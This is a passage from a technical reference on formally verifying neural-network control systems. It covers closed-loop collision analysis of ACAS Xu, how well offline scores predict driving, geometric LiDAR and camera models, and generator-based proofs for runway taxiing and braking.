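The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is a fairer test of whether proofs about components carry over, because its networks do not process images. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation, stored the results in a very large table, and then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Each network has 300 units and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

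In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex together with ten properties of these networks. One property requires that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not answer "clear of conflict". In numbers, it covers distances ρ from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction θ within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading ψ of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second:

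The advisory is not "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying in nearly the opposite direction to the ownship (a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians). This applies when the ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960.

Checking the ten properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

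Proving that the network satisfies the property shows very little about whether aircraft will collide, although the property reads like a safety requirement. Two aircraft at those speeds approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn that begins then is too late. A system could allow the collision even if its network satisfies the property, because the outcome depends on the advisories issued during the previous minute.

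### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop rather than the network alone. They define a collision as any state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Every run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, which is outside the system's range. The assumptions favour the system. Its sensors are exact, its own aircraft follows every advisory instantly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. The real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

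Their method changes the system slightly. Before a network runs, the modified system rounds the state to a grid, at first with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states in one grid cell then receive the same advisory, and the verifier can find out which by running the network once. It never has to reason about the units inside the network, so the size and type of network hardly matter. The search starts from the collisions and goes back in time:

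1. Divide all collision states into small pieces. The first grid gives 1,267,200 pieces, each with a particular last advisory, such as "weak right".
2. For one piece, calculate where the aircraft were a second earlier if they flew under that advisory. The equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate, so this set of earlier states is exact.
3. Find the grid cells that overlap the earlier set. Run each network that could have been active on each of them, and keep only the cells for which it advises "weak right". The other cells cannot have led to this collision.
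4. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a complete run from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the remaining cells. If no cells remain, no run leads to this piece.

If the search eliminates every piece, the rounded system is safe. If it finds a complete run, Bak and Tran replay that run on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay does not end in a collision, they make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original one.

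Finding a collision in the original system usually took less than a minute. In one case, the system's own aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (125 kilometres per hour). The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, behind it, at the same altitude and nearly ten times as fast. The system's output is "clear of conflict" for the first seven seconds. At a distance of 54,540 feet, it advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns for the rest of the run. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 253 feet apart. A calculation from the starting positions shows that they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight on, so the safety system caused the collision.

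Such a case can occur even in a system with a good safety record in simulation. Evaluators usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can prevent many collisions, cause a few new ones, and still reduce the total. That may be acceptable, but engineers should know which collisions are new, and random simulation finds them slowly. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at constant altitude, and only about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, there were 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million encounters. The fastest own aircraft in any of those rare collisions flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

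### The speeds at which the proof succeeds

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed. For speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with a grid of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved that the rounded system never has a collision. The proof covered all permitted intruder speeds, from 0 to 1,200 feet per second, and took 32 minutes for 3.7 million cases. For aircraft speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, however, they found a collision in the original system, at 964 feet per second.

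The proof applies to the rounded system, so an operator relying on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest doing this because they expect it to reduce performance only slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. At the highest permitted speeds, two aircraft meeting head-on would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran mention standard methods for extending the analysis to continuous time but did not apply them. The collisions they found are still valid, because each occurs at the moment of a check. Few unmanned aircraft can reach 1,000 feet per second, which is about 1,100 kilometres per hour.

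Closed-loop proofs can also succeed at low speeds if they cover a narrow enough set of conditions. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved a simplified relative of ACAS Xu safe for one pair of speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second, which took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

ACAS Xu is therefore a clear case in which component proofs did not carry over to the system, even though its inputs were precisely defined and its sensors were assumed to be perfect. Its networks also violate some of their single-pass properties, but there is little reason to expect that repairing those violations would remove the collisions. Each of the ten properties restricts a single advisory, whereas the collision described above results from more than fifty right-turn advisories in a row.

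### Prediction error and driving

For networks that process camera images, most of the evidence comes from tests. Researchers score a network on recorded images, let it drive, and compare the two results.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) scored networks that map a camera image directly to a steering angle, both offline and online. The networks learned to imitate an automated expert that drove for 80 hours in the CARLA simulator with access to the exact positions of everything in it. The team varied the networks by changing the number of layers, the training data and other settings. The offline score was the average difference between a network's steering angle and the expert's on recorded images. For the online score, each network attempted 25 trips through a simulated town with other traffic, either in a familiar town at noon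 or in an unfamiliar one in the rain at sunset. The team recorded how many trips each network completed and how far it drove between infractions such as collisions.

Prediction error was only weakly correlated with driving performance. Two networks with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove, and some with a fairly high error drove well.

One reason is that an average ignores the order of the errors. Suppose two cars travel at 35 kilometres per hour and each is always one degree off the right direction. The first car's error changes sign with every frame, ten times a second, so it wobbles by less than two centimetres. The second car's error is always to the left. If nothing corrects it, that car drifts 1.7 metres in ten seconds and leaves its lane. The average squared error is the same for both. Codevilla and colleagues therefore also tested scores that add up the signed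 errors over several frames before averaging:

(1/N) Σ_i | Σ_{t=0..T} (a_{i+t} − â_{i+t}) v_{i+t} |

Here a is the expert's steering angle, â is the network's, v is the speed, N is the number of starting frames and T is the number of time steps ahead that the inner sum covers. The inner sum stays close to zero for the wobbling car but keeps growing for the drifting car.

The choice of test images also mattered. Recordings of an expert show the road almost only from the middle of the lane, but a network's mistakes can move the car away from there. Errors on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side predicted driving quality better than errors on images from the front camera alone. The best new score's correlation with driving quality was more than 60 per cent higher than that of the squared error. The results come from one simulator and from networks that controlled only the steering,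 while the expert controlled the throttle and brakes.

### Studies that find more agreement

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Fitash Ul Haq, Donghwan Shin and colleagues also tested networks that steer a car. In their experiments, offline tests missed many of the safety violations that appeared once the network was driving, so a good offline result was weak evidence of safety. However, large prediction errors in offline tests always led to severe violations online.

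Andrea Stocco, Brian Pulfer and Paolo Tonella repeated that study in *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), and added a small radio-controlled car on a physical track. They questioned several assumptions of the original comparison and found much better agreement. Failures of the network alone matched failures of the driving car, in simulation and on the track, provided that the images they compared showed the stretch of road just before the failure, looked similar in both tests and had accurate labels.

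This finding narrows the disagreement between the studies by suggesting that much of it comes from averaging over images unrelated to the failure. However, an engineer can identify the stretch of road just before a failure only after the car has failed there. The replication therefore shows that component errors can explain system failures, but not that a component test can predict them.

Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler tried to build the missing context into the score itself. Their *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) deals with networks that detect surrounding vehicles. They feed a route planner first with the true positions of the vehicles and then with the detected ones. The planner returns a probability distribution over the car's future positions each time, and the score is the difference between the two distributions:

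score = KL( p(future | true objects) ‖ p(future | detected objects) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Missing a car 80 metres behind barely changes the plan and gets a small penalty, while missing a car directly ahead gets a large one. The team also chose scenes in which their score and standard detection scores disagreed about which errors were worse, and asked people to judge. People agreed with the new score 79 per cent of the time. This supports the score, but the test relied on people's opinions of scenes instead of letting the car drive. The score also depends on the planner, so a company with a different planner would have to recalculate it.

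### Errors that the system absorbs

Network errors that look alarming can also be harmless in the full system. Earlier researchers had shown that altered stop signs could deceive detection networks, and reported high success rates on images. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested representative examples of these attacks on a complete driving system, and none made the car violate a traffic rule. A car approaching a stop sign has many chances to detect it, so it can miss the sign in some frames and still stop in time.

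They traced the difference partly to the earlier studies ignoring the vehicle's motion and the rest of the driving software. When they took these into account, the rate of violations rose by around 70 per cent. The result therefore does not show that the system is safe. The success rate on images was the wrong measure, because it exaggerated the danger at first and did not show how much worse an attack designed for the whole system could be.

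In Bennaceur and colleagues' experiments with child pedestrians, a change to the braking controller also helped far more than a more accurate detector did.

All these experiments use a small number of networks, and nearly all of them use simulators, so the size of the gap they measure may not be typical. Their results are more consistent about what causes the gap. A component score predicts the system's behaviour when the score is computed on images from situations the system actually encounters and weights errors by their effect on the next decisions. Meeting either condition requires information about the vehicle and its surroundings.

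### Cheaper proofs and the missing property

Proofs are rapidly becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Language models suit the task because a small, trusted program checks every proof. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

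AI has also made network verifiers easier to build. Stanley Bak, a co-author of the ACAS Xu study, and Doug Wehbe had Claude write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. In the main track, it solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers.

The property proved for the 123 libraries is general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system, and show that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Almost any program should meet this requirement, so nobody had to define what each library is for. Local robustness is general in the same way, which is why the competition can pose thousands of instances of it. Proofs that take less effort will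 extend such properties to larger networks and larger sets of inputs, but they will still not establish that a system avoids collisions.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree with Ammann that as proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification and its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the history of ACAS Xu supports their view. Faster tools cut the computation time for the ten properties from days to seconds, but the collisions were found only when someone asked a different question.

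The system-level property "never closer than 500 feet at the same altitude" was easy to state precisely, but there had been no practical way to check it across the full range of speeds. Making such properties easier to prove should help a good deal in cases like this one, where engineers know the equations of motion and the network's inputs are numbers. It should also help with the handwritten controllers in camera-based systems.

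If the system includes a camera, the proof also needs a model of the camera. AI systems can draft such models and try many of them quickly. But a proof checker cannot verify that any of them matches the real camera, so someone still has to compare the model with images from real roads.

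## Proofs with a geometric model of the sensor and scene

CAMUS left the function g, which maps states to sensor data, to a future simulator. In simple surroundings, engineers can write g by hand because light travels in straight lines. A laser beam stops at the first wall it meets, and a camera records a point in the scene at the place where a straight line from that point through the lens meets the image plane.

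### Uncertain surroundings and exact observations

Some closed-loop proofs model the environment but still give the network the exact state. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) study a ReLU network whose environment can respond to each action in several ways. They prove that no algorithm can decide reachability for all such systems either, so their tool checks only a fixed number of steps. It encodes the network and all the environment's possible responses as linear constraints, with a variable for each ReLU unit that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the constraints and violate the property. If there are none, the property holds for that number of steps.

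In one test, a network steers an agent across an icy grid of nine squares, some of which are holes. The agent may slide to the left or right of the intended direction. The tool proved that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps, but also found that it is not guaranteed to reach the goal in that time.

A second test concerns VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The uncertain part is the pilot, who may respond to an advisory with any of three accelerations. In one run the tool found, another aircraft is 129 feet below, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second. The system advises a climb every second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at 8.05 feet per second squared, the gentlest response in the model. Three seconds later the vertical gap is 97.7 feet, less than the required 100. The aircraft are still 22 seconds from losing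 their horizontal separation, so this is not yet a near miss. For a slower initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tool proved that the gap exceeds 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. The proof covers every sequence of the three accelerations over that time, up to 59,049 in all, but it does not cover accelerations between those three values.

### Laser beams and walls

A LiDAR scanner uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, modelled a robot that carries such a scanner among flat-sided obstacles. Suppose the robot is at (x, y) and a beam at angle θ hits a wall along the line x = 10. The measured distance is

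r = (10 − x) / cos θ

and the network receives the point where the beam ends, relative to the robot:

(r cos θ, r sin θ) = (10 − x, (10 − x) tan θ)

If θ is fixed, both numbers are linear functions of x. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the floor into regions in which each beam always hits the same wall. Within each region, g is linear, and a solver can combine it with the equations for the network and the robot's motion. With 8 beams and 8 obstacle corners, there are 111 regions. With 298 beams and 12 corners, there are 142,487, which their program computed in 87 seconds. The robot must never turn, because turning changes θ, which makes g nonlinear.

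In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) allowed the vehicle to turn, training networks to steer a small racing car around a square of corridors using only LiDAR distances. Each distance is d / cos φ, where d is the car's distance from the wall and φ is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the wall. This distance changes rapidly with φ when a beam nearly grazes the wall. If the wall is 1 metre away, a beam at 75 degrees measures 3.86 metres and a beam at 76 degrees measures 4.13, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading becomes 27 centimetres in the measurement. For a beam that meets the wall head-on, the same one-degree change alters the measurement by less than a millimetre. Near a corner, the verifier also has to follow a separate branch for each wall that a beam might hit.

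The property was that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough for one turn. The car could start anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide. The team's verifier, Verisig, translates the network into the same kind of equations as those for the car's motion, so that one reachability tool can analyse both. It proved the property for seven of the twelve networks that used 21 beams. With 41 beams, it nearly succeeded for one of two networks, proving the property for 98 of the 100 slices into which the team had divided the starting range. Each of those 98 took 3.3 hours on average. With 61 beams, it never finished. A full scan has 1,081 beams. About a tenth of the computing time went to the network, and the rest went to the car's motion and the LiDAR equations.

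The team then had each of the twelve 21-beam networks drive the car ten times in a real corridor of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

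The results in the covered corridor suggest that the equations describe the LiDAR well when nothing reflects the beams away. Ivanov and colleagues also say the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving there, but the networks without a proof did about as well. Those proofs were missing only because the tool had crashed or run out of time. In the uncovered corridor, five of the seven networks with a proof drove safely in nine of ten runs each, but one did so in only two runs and another in none. Verisig had needed to divide the starting range into thinner slices for these last two networks than for the other five. Needing thinner slices may therefore be a warning sign, although the two groups were also trained differently.

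Most of the additional crashes came from beams that bounced off shiny surfaces, which the scanner reports as open space. The proofs would still have failed if the model had included these lost beams. When the team removed five beams near the turn in simulation, the four networks they tried drove safely in only 24 to 83 per cent of runs, so the property is false for such a model. The team could not train a network that tolerated the missing beams. According to Mitra and colleagues, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later combined an idealised LiDAR model with a second model, learned from real scans, of which beams fail.

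### A runway seen through a pinhole camera

The simplest camera model is a pinhole, which maps each point in space to one point in the image. If a point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of it, its column u and row v in the image are

u = u₀ + F X / Z

v = v₀ − F Y / Z

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image and F is the focal length in pixels. Rounding u and v down gives the pixel that records the point.

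*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this model to a landing aircraft. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, and the scene consists of the two long edges of a runway, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. A pixel is 1 if a runway edge passes through it and 0 otherwise.

For a small example, let F be 16 pixels and the centre (8, 8). The aircraft flies level and in line with the runway, 110 metres up and 400 metres before its start. The near end of the left edge then has X = −20, Y = −110 and Z = 400, so

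u = 8 + 16 × (−20) / 400 = 7.2

v = 8 − 16 × (−110) / 400 = 12.4

The far end has Z = 3,400, which gives u = 7.91 and v = 8.52. The left edge therefore appears as five pixels in column 7, from row 8 to row 12. The right edge appears as the five pixels next to them in column 8.

NNLander-VeriF turns this camera into a neural network and verifies it together with the controller:

1. Describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, instead of in metres. A ReLU network cannot compute the division by Z exactly, so the new coordinates already include it.
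2. Build the camera network by hand. A pixel should be 1 if the runway edge crosses one of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, which the network can test by comparing the signs of a few weighted sums. Two numbers a and b have the same sign if |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and ReLU units can compute absolute values because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). This takes 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 in total.
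3. Connect the camera network to the controller, a trained network with 256 units. The combined network maps the aircraft's position directly to a command that raises or lowers the nose.
4. Divide the possible positions into 4,096 small cubes. From the equations of motion, calculate how much the command may vary within a cube before the aircraft could violate the property.
5. Have an ordinary network verifier prove, for each cube, that the command never differs from its value at the centre by more than this amount.

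The last step is a local robustness check like those in the verification competition, except that its input is a position instead of an image, so the verifier doesn't have to consider meaningless patterns of pixels.

The verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give running times for the first 500 cubes and for a random sample of 100, and they report that the system satisfied its property. The property was narrow, requiring the aircraft to avoid one unsafe combination of position and pitch. The analysis covered 20 steps, which is two seconds or about 50 metres of flight.

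The camera network also cannot match the pinhole camera exactly. A pixel in the pinhole image jumps from 0 to 1 when the runway edge enters it, but a ReLU network's output changes gradually. The network's test for a crossing returns a number that shrinks to zero as the crossing point approaches a corner of the pixel. A real aircraft would also need software to reduce a photograph to two white lines, and the proof does not cover that software, which is itself a perception system.

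### Positions that produce the same image

In the runway example, the image stays the same if the aircraft moves almost 5 metres to either side, because the ends of both runway edges stay in the same pixels. The image also stays the same at any altitude between 100 and 125 metres. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues call such a set of positions an image-invariant region. The controller receives the same image throughout the region, so it chooses the same action. Bak and Tran had to round the state of ACAS Xu to get this effect, but a digital camera already rounds positions to whole pixels.

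Their scenes come from 3D design software, which represents every object as a set of coloured triangles. In their renderer, the image of a triangle depends only on the pixels that contain its three corners. An invariant region is therefore a set of camera positions from which every corner stays in its pixel. If columns are numbered from the centre of the image, a camera at (x, z) records a corner at (x₀, z₀) in column a when

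a ≤ F (x₀ − x) / (z − z₀) < a + 1

Multiplying by z − z₀ turns this into two linear inequalities in x and z, so the regions have flat sides and a program can handle them exactly.

The verifier divides a drone's starting positions into invariant regions and runs the network once for each. It moves each region in the direction the network chose, divides the result again and repeats. The drone is safe if no region sweeps through a triangle before reaching the target. Because the drone in the model must advance by a minimum distance at every step, the procedure ends with a definite answer. However, the number of regions grows quickly with the detail of the scene. According to Mitra and colleagues, the method handled road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges and took about an hour for the largest.

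In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues give up the exact division to handle larger scenes. They compute one interval image for a set of positions, which stores the lowest and highest possible value of each colour in each pixel. If the aircraft in the runway example may be anywhere from the centre line to 10 metres left of it, only three pixels vary, all at the near end of the right edge. The camera can produce three different images from these positions, but the interval image allows all eight combinations of the three pixels.

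A network verifier then determines which actions the controller might choose for any image within the intervals. If one of these actions could lead to a collision, the method traces the path back to the starting positions, splits those into smaller sets and repeats the analysis. With this looser description, Habeeb and colleagues could verify scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

Both methods treat the drone as a point that moves at exactly the velocity the controller sets, with a camera that always faces the same way. The triangles have fixed colours, so the lighting in the model never changes.

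### Objects that move separately

An interval image discards the connection between a pixel's value and the position of the camera or object. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, keep part of it by bounding each pixel between two linear functions of an object's position or angle. For each object they start with a picture and a mask, which gives the object's opacity α at every pixel. When the object moves, the picture and the mask shift or rotate together. With a single object, the final image is

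pixel = (1 − α) × background + α × object

and further objects are layers on top.

They tested the method on three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and swinging an arm with two joints. The second part of the arm moves with the end of the first part and also rotates by its own angle, so its position in the image depends on both angles. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, computing the bounds took between 4 and 26 seconds. The method then passes these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to over-approximate the reachable set.

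The sets were informative for several steps but grew looser over time, and larger images tended to give looser bounds. Estornell and colleagues suggest that larger images may be harder to bound, or that the networks trained on them may behave less predictably. The exercises are computer drawings, so a geometric model can describe them completely. The researchers write that for a real machine, the method would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

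### Readable assumptions and missing effects

The main advantage of a geometric model is that people can read its assumptions. An engineer can look up the width of the runway, the focal length and the list of triangles, and notice that the list contains no other aircraft. Nobody can do this with a generator trained on images. Some geometric models are also easy to change. Engineers can give the drone verifier a new scene by supplying a new file, but they have to rebuild NNLander-VeriF's camera model for each environment, as Mitra and colleagues point out.

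The equations leave out most of what makes real images difficult, including rain, glare, moving shadows, dirt on the lens, and any object the engineer forgot to list. Even small optical effects can matter. In the runway example, the near end of the right edge is at u = 8.8. If the lens bends light enough to shift that point by 0.3 pixels, it lands in the next column, and the controller receives an image that the proof did not cover for that position. An engineer can allow for such a shift by widening the range of each pixel, but this causes more false alarms. Rain and glare are much harder to include, because the geometry gives no limit on how far they can change a pixel.

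These proofs are therefore most convincing where people control the surroundings, such as a warehouse with plain walls and a LiDAR scanner. The covered corridor nearly met these conditions, but about one run in eleven still ended in a crash.

Reconstructing a scene from photographs is one way to add realistic texture. A neural radiance field is a network that is fitted to photographs of a place and can render it from new positions. A Gaussian splat scene does the same with many soft coloured blobs, which the renderer projects onto the image and blends much like the masks above. Because these operations are explicit formulas, a verifier can in principle bound every pixel over a range of camera positions. Researchers call this abstract rendering.

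Such bounds would apply to the reconstruction, not the place itself. Mitra and colleagues describe a safety method that uses a radiance field to predict the next camera image, whose designers left bounds on the reconstruction error to future work. An ordinary reconstruction also keeps the light and weather in the source photographs.

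## Proofs with a learned image generator in place of the camera

When a scene can't be described as lines and triangles, an engineer can train a network to generate the images. The generator computes an image g(s, z) from the state s and a latent z, a short list of numbers that accounts for differences between images taken in the same state. For an aircraft on a runway, s holds the offset and heading, and z might determine whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The network learns from camera or simulator images, each labelled with the state in which it was recorded.

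The generator g and the controller under test C together form a single neural network, C(g(s, z)), whose few inputs are the state s and the latent z. Existing neural-network verifiers can bound its output over a set of states and latents. The result covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but no others.

### Plausible counterexamples

In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) used this construction to keep verifiers from returning meaningless images as counterexamples. They placed a generator in front of a network that labels small pictures of clothing, and tested 20 properties. One was that whenever the network labels a picture "sneaker", it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". For the network alone, seven falsification and verification tools returned counterexamples that mostly looked like noise. With the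 generator in front, many counterexamples resembled boots, trousers or sandals, and there were fewer of them. The most productive tool found 71 instead of 85.

One verifier also completed 25 proofs, although no tool had proved any of the properties for the network alone. The generator had only two latent variables and one layer of 24 hidden units, so the proofs cover a narrow range of clothes. It had to be this simple partly because most image generators end in a smooth function such as the sigmoid, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, and many verifiers accept only ReLU units. This generator uses a function made of three straight segments in place of the sigmoid. *VeriFlow* (2024) joins a different kind of generator, a flow model, to a classifier of handwritten digits in the same way.

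A generator used to search for failures needs to make only plausible images, though it can miss some real ones with little harm. In a proof, the generator needs to cover every real image, and implausible extras only cause false alarms. Toledo and colleagues point out the same difference for environment models in general.

Most of the closed-loop proofs nevertheless use generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have a reputation for sharp images and poor coverage. A GAN trains the generator together with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability D(o, s) that an image o of state s is genuine. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the average of

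log(1 − D(g(s, z), s))

while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from genuine ones. The formula rewards convincing images, but no term in it directly penalises the omission of a whole kind of image. Researchers call it mode collapse when a generator ends up producing only a few kinds.

### TaxiNet on a generated runway

Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues applied the construction to a closed-loop system in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They collected 10,000 flight-simulator images from the same 200 metres of runway, with offsets up to 11 metres and heading errors up to 30 degrees. They reduced the images to the small greyscale format that TinyTaxiNet takes as input.

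The verifiers of the time could not handle a typical convolutional GAN, so the team trained one and then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce its images. The team also tried training the simpler network directly against the discriminator, but it underwent mode collapse and seemed to generate only views from between the dashes of the centre line.

With the generator in front, TaxiNet has four inputs: the offset p, the heading error θ and two latents. The proof then takes four steps:

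1. Divide the states into 128 by 128 cells, each 17 centimetres wide and about half a degree high.
2. For each cell, have a verifier find the smallest and largest steering angle that the controller can choose, over all states in the cell and all permitted latents.
3. Calculate from the equations of motion which cells the aircraft could enter next.
4. Mark every cell more than 10 metres from the centre line as a failure. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could enter a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes. The unmarked cells are safe.

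The aircraft stays on the runway from any offset within the limits if its heading error is reasonably small. The analysis is inconclusive for aircraft near the edge that point away from the centre line, and many of these probably leave the runway. An aircraft that starts anywhere within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line reaches a small region around the line within 16 seconds and stays there.

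*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) extends this approach to the moments between time steps. In *Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*, Ma (2024) applies a generator to a car following a lane in the CARLA simulator and trains the network so that its properties are easier to prove.

### How many images the generator covers

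Because the proof holds only for generated images, Katz and colleagues measured how well these cover the originals. For each training image o_i, recorded in state s_i, they computed the distance to the closest image that the generator can produce:

d_i = min over z of ‖g(s_i, z) − o_i‖

A verifier can solve this problem because it amounts to finding a network's lowest output over a range of inputs. Turning one white pixel black corresponds to a distance of 1. The recall at radius r is the share of images with d_i at most r. The distilled generator had clearly higher recall than the one with mode collapse.

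The measure is good for comparing generators but can't complete the proof. If a runway image lies at a distance of 0.3 from its closest generated image, the proof does not cover it, and TaxiNet may respond to it differently. To cover it, the verifier would also have to allow every generated image to change by 0.3, which the team left to future work. The distance also weights all pixels equally. In the worst-covered image, the line at the edge of the runway appears at a slightly wrong angle, and an aircraft might well steer by that line. The team measured recall on the images used for training, so recall may be lower on new images.

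The generator was trained with latents between −1 and 1, but the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8 because the generator often produced images with visible flaws near the ends of the full range. The narrower range hardly changed the recall, which supports the choice, but it excludes 36 per cent of the latent combinations because of how the images looked.

### Unrolling several steps into one network

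The reachable sets in this method are too large because of two kinds of error, which *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) calls one-step and multi-step error. One-step error arises because the verifier computes a range of steering angles for the whole cell and then combines it with every state in the cell. An aircraft at the left side of a cell may then receive a steering angle that the controller would choose only at the right side. Multi-step error arises because the method rounds the result up to whole cells after every step.

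To reduce one-step error, they add the equations of motion to the network, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. To reduce multi-step error, they unroll the loop by chaining three copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion into one large network. This network computes the state three steps ahead from the present state and three sets of latents, so the verifier rounds to cells once instead of three times.

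On the taxiing problem, a single starting cell led to 55 possible cells after two steps with the original method and 25 with two unrolled steps. The region where the aircraft finally stays shrank from 661 cells to 240. Unrolling two steps took about 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for one.

The same paper introduced the braking benchmark whose equations of motion appear at the start of this reference. The car has to stop before it reaches the obstacle. Each state combines a distance of up to 60 metres with a speed of up to 30 metres per second, and the state space is divided into 100 by 100 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A GAN with four latent variables generates greyscale images.

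When it analysed one step at a time, the method proved no cell safe, even for a car 60 metres away that was barely moving. At 0.3 metres per second, a car covers 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. Its set of possible positions overlaps the next cell by 1.5 centimetres, and the method counts that whole cell as reachable. The same happens at each later step, and rounding keeps the speed from falling to zero. After about five seconds, the modelled car has crossed all 100 cells and hits the obstacle.

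With two unrolled steps, the method verified 384 cells, and with three it verified 2,669. Random simulation, with 5,000 runs per cell, found collisions from 3,463 cells. The remaining 3,868 were left open, neither verified nor found to lead to a collision. Reducing the number of decisions per second made the proof easier, because the car moves further between roundings. At ten decisions per second instead of twenty, the method left 7.4 per cent of the cells open, while the number of cells with collisions rose by 1.7 per cent. An engineer might accept a slightly worse controller to get a much more complete proof.

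### Forward and backward analysis

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of the same benchmark with the same generator. Their procedure first searches each cell for collisions. If it finds none, it uses forward analysis to compute the reachable set step by step until the car has stopped or might have hit the obstacle. When that set is too loose, the procedure adjusts the approximations inside the verifier and divides the cell into smaller ones, then moves on to unrolling.

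Like Bak and Tran's search, backward analysis starts from the collision. It over-approximates the set of states from which the car could still hit the obstacle in the time left. If the forward set at some intermediate step does not overlap this set, the car is safe and the forward analysis can stop. For example, suppose forward analysis shows that the car is at least 5 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 3 metres per second. In this benchmark the car slows by 2.53 metres per second each second even with the brakes off, so it stops in less than 2 metres whatever the network outputs.

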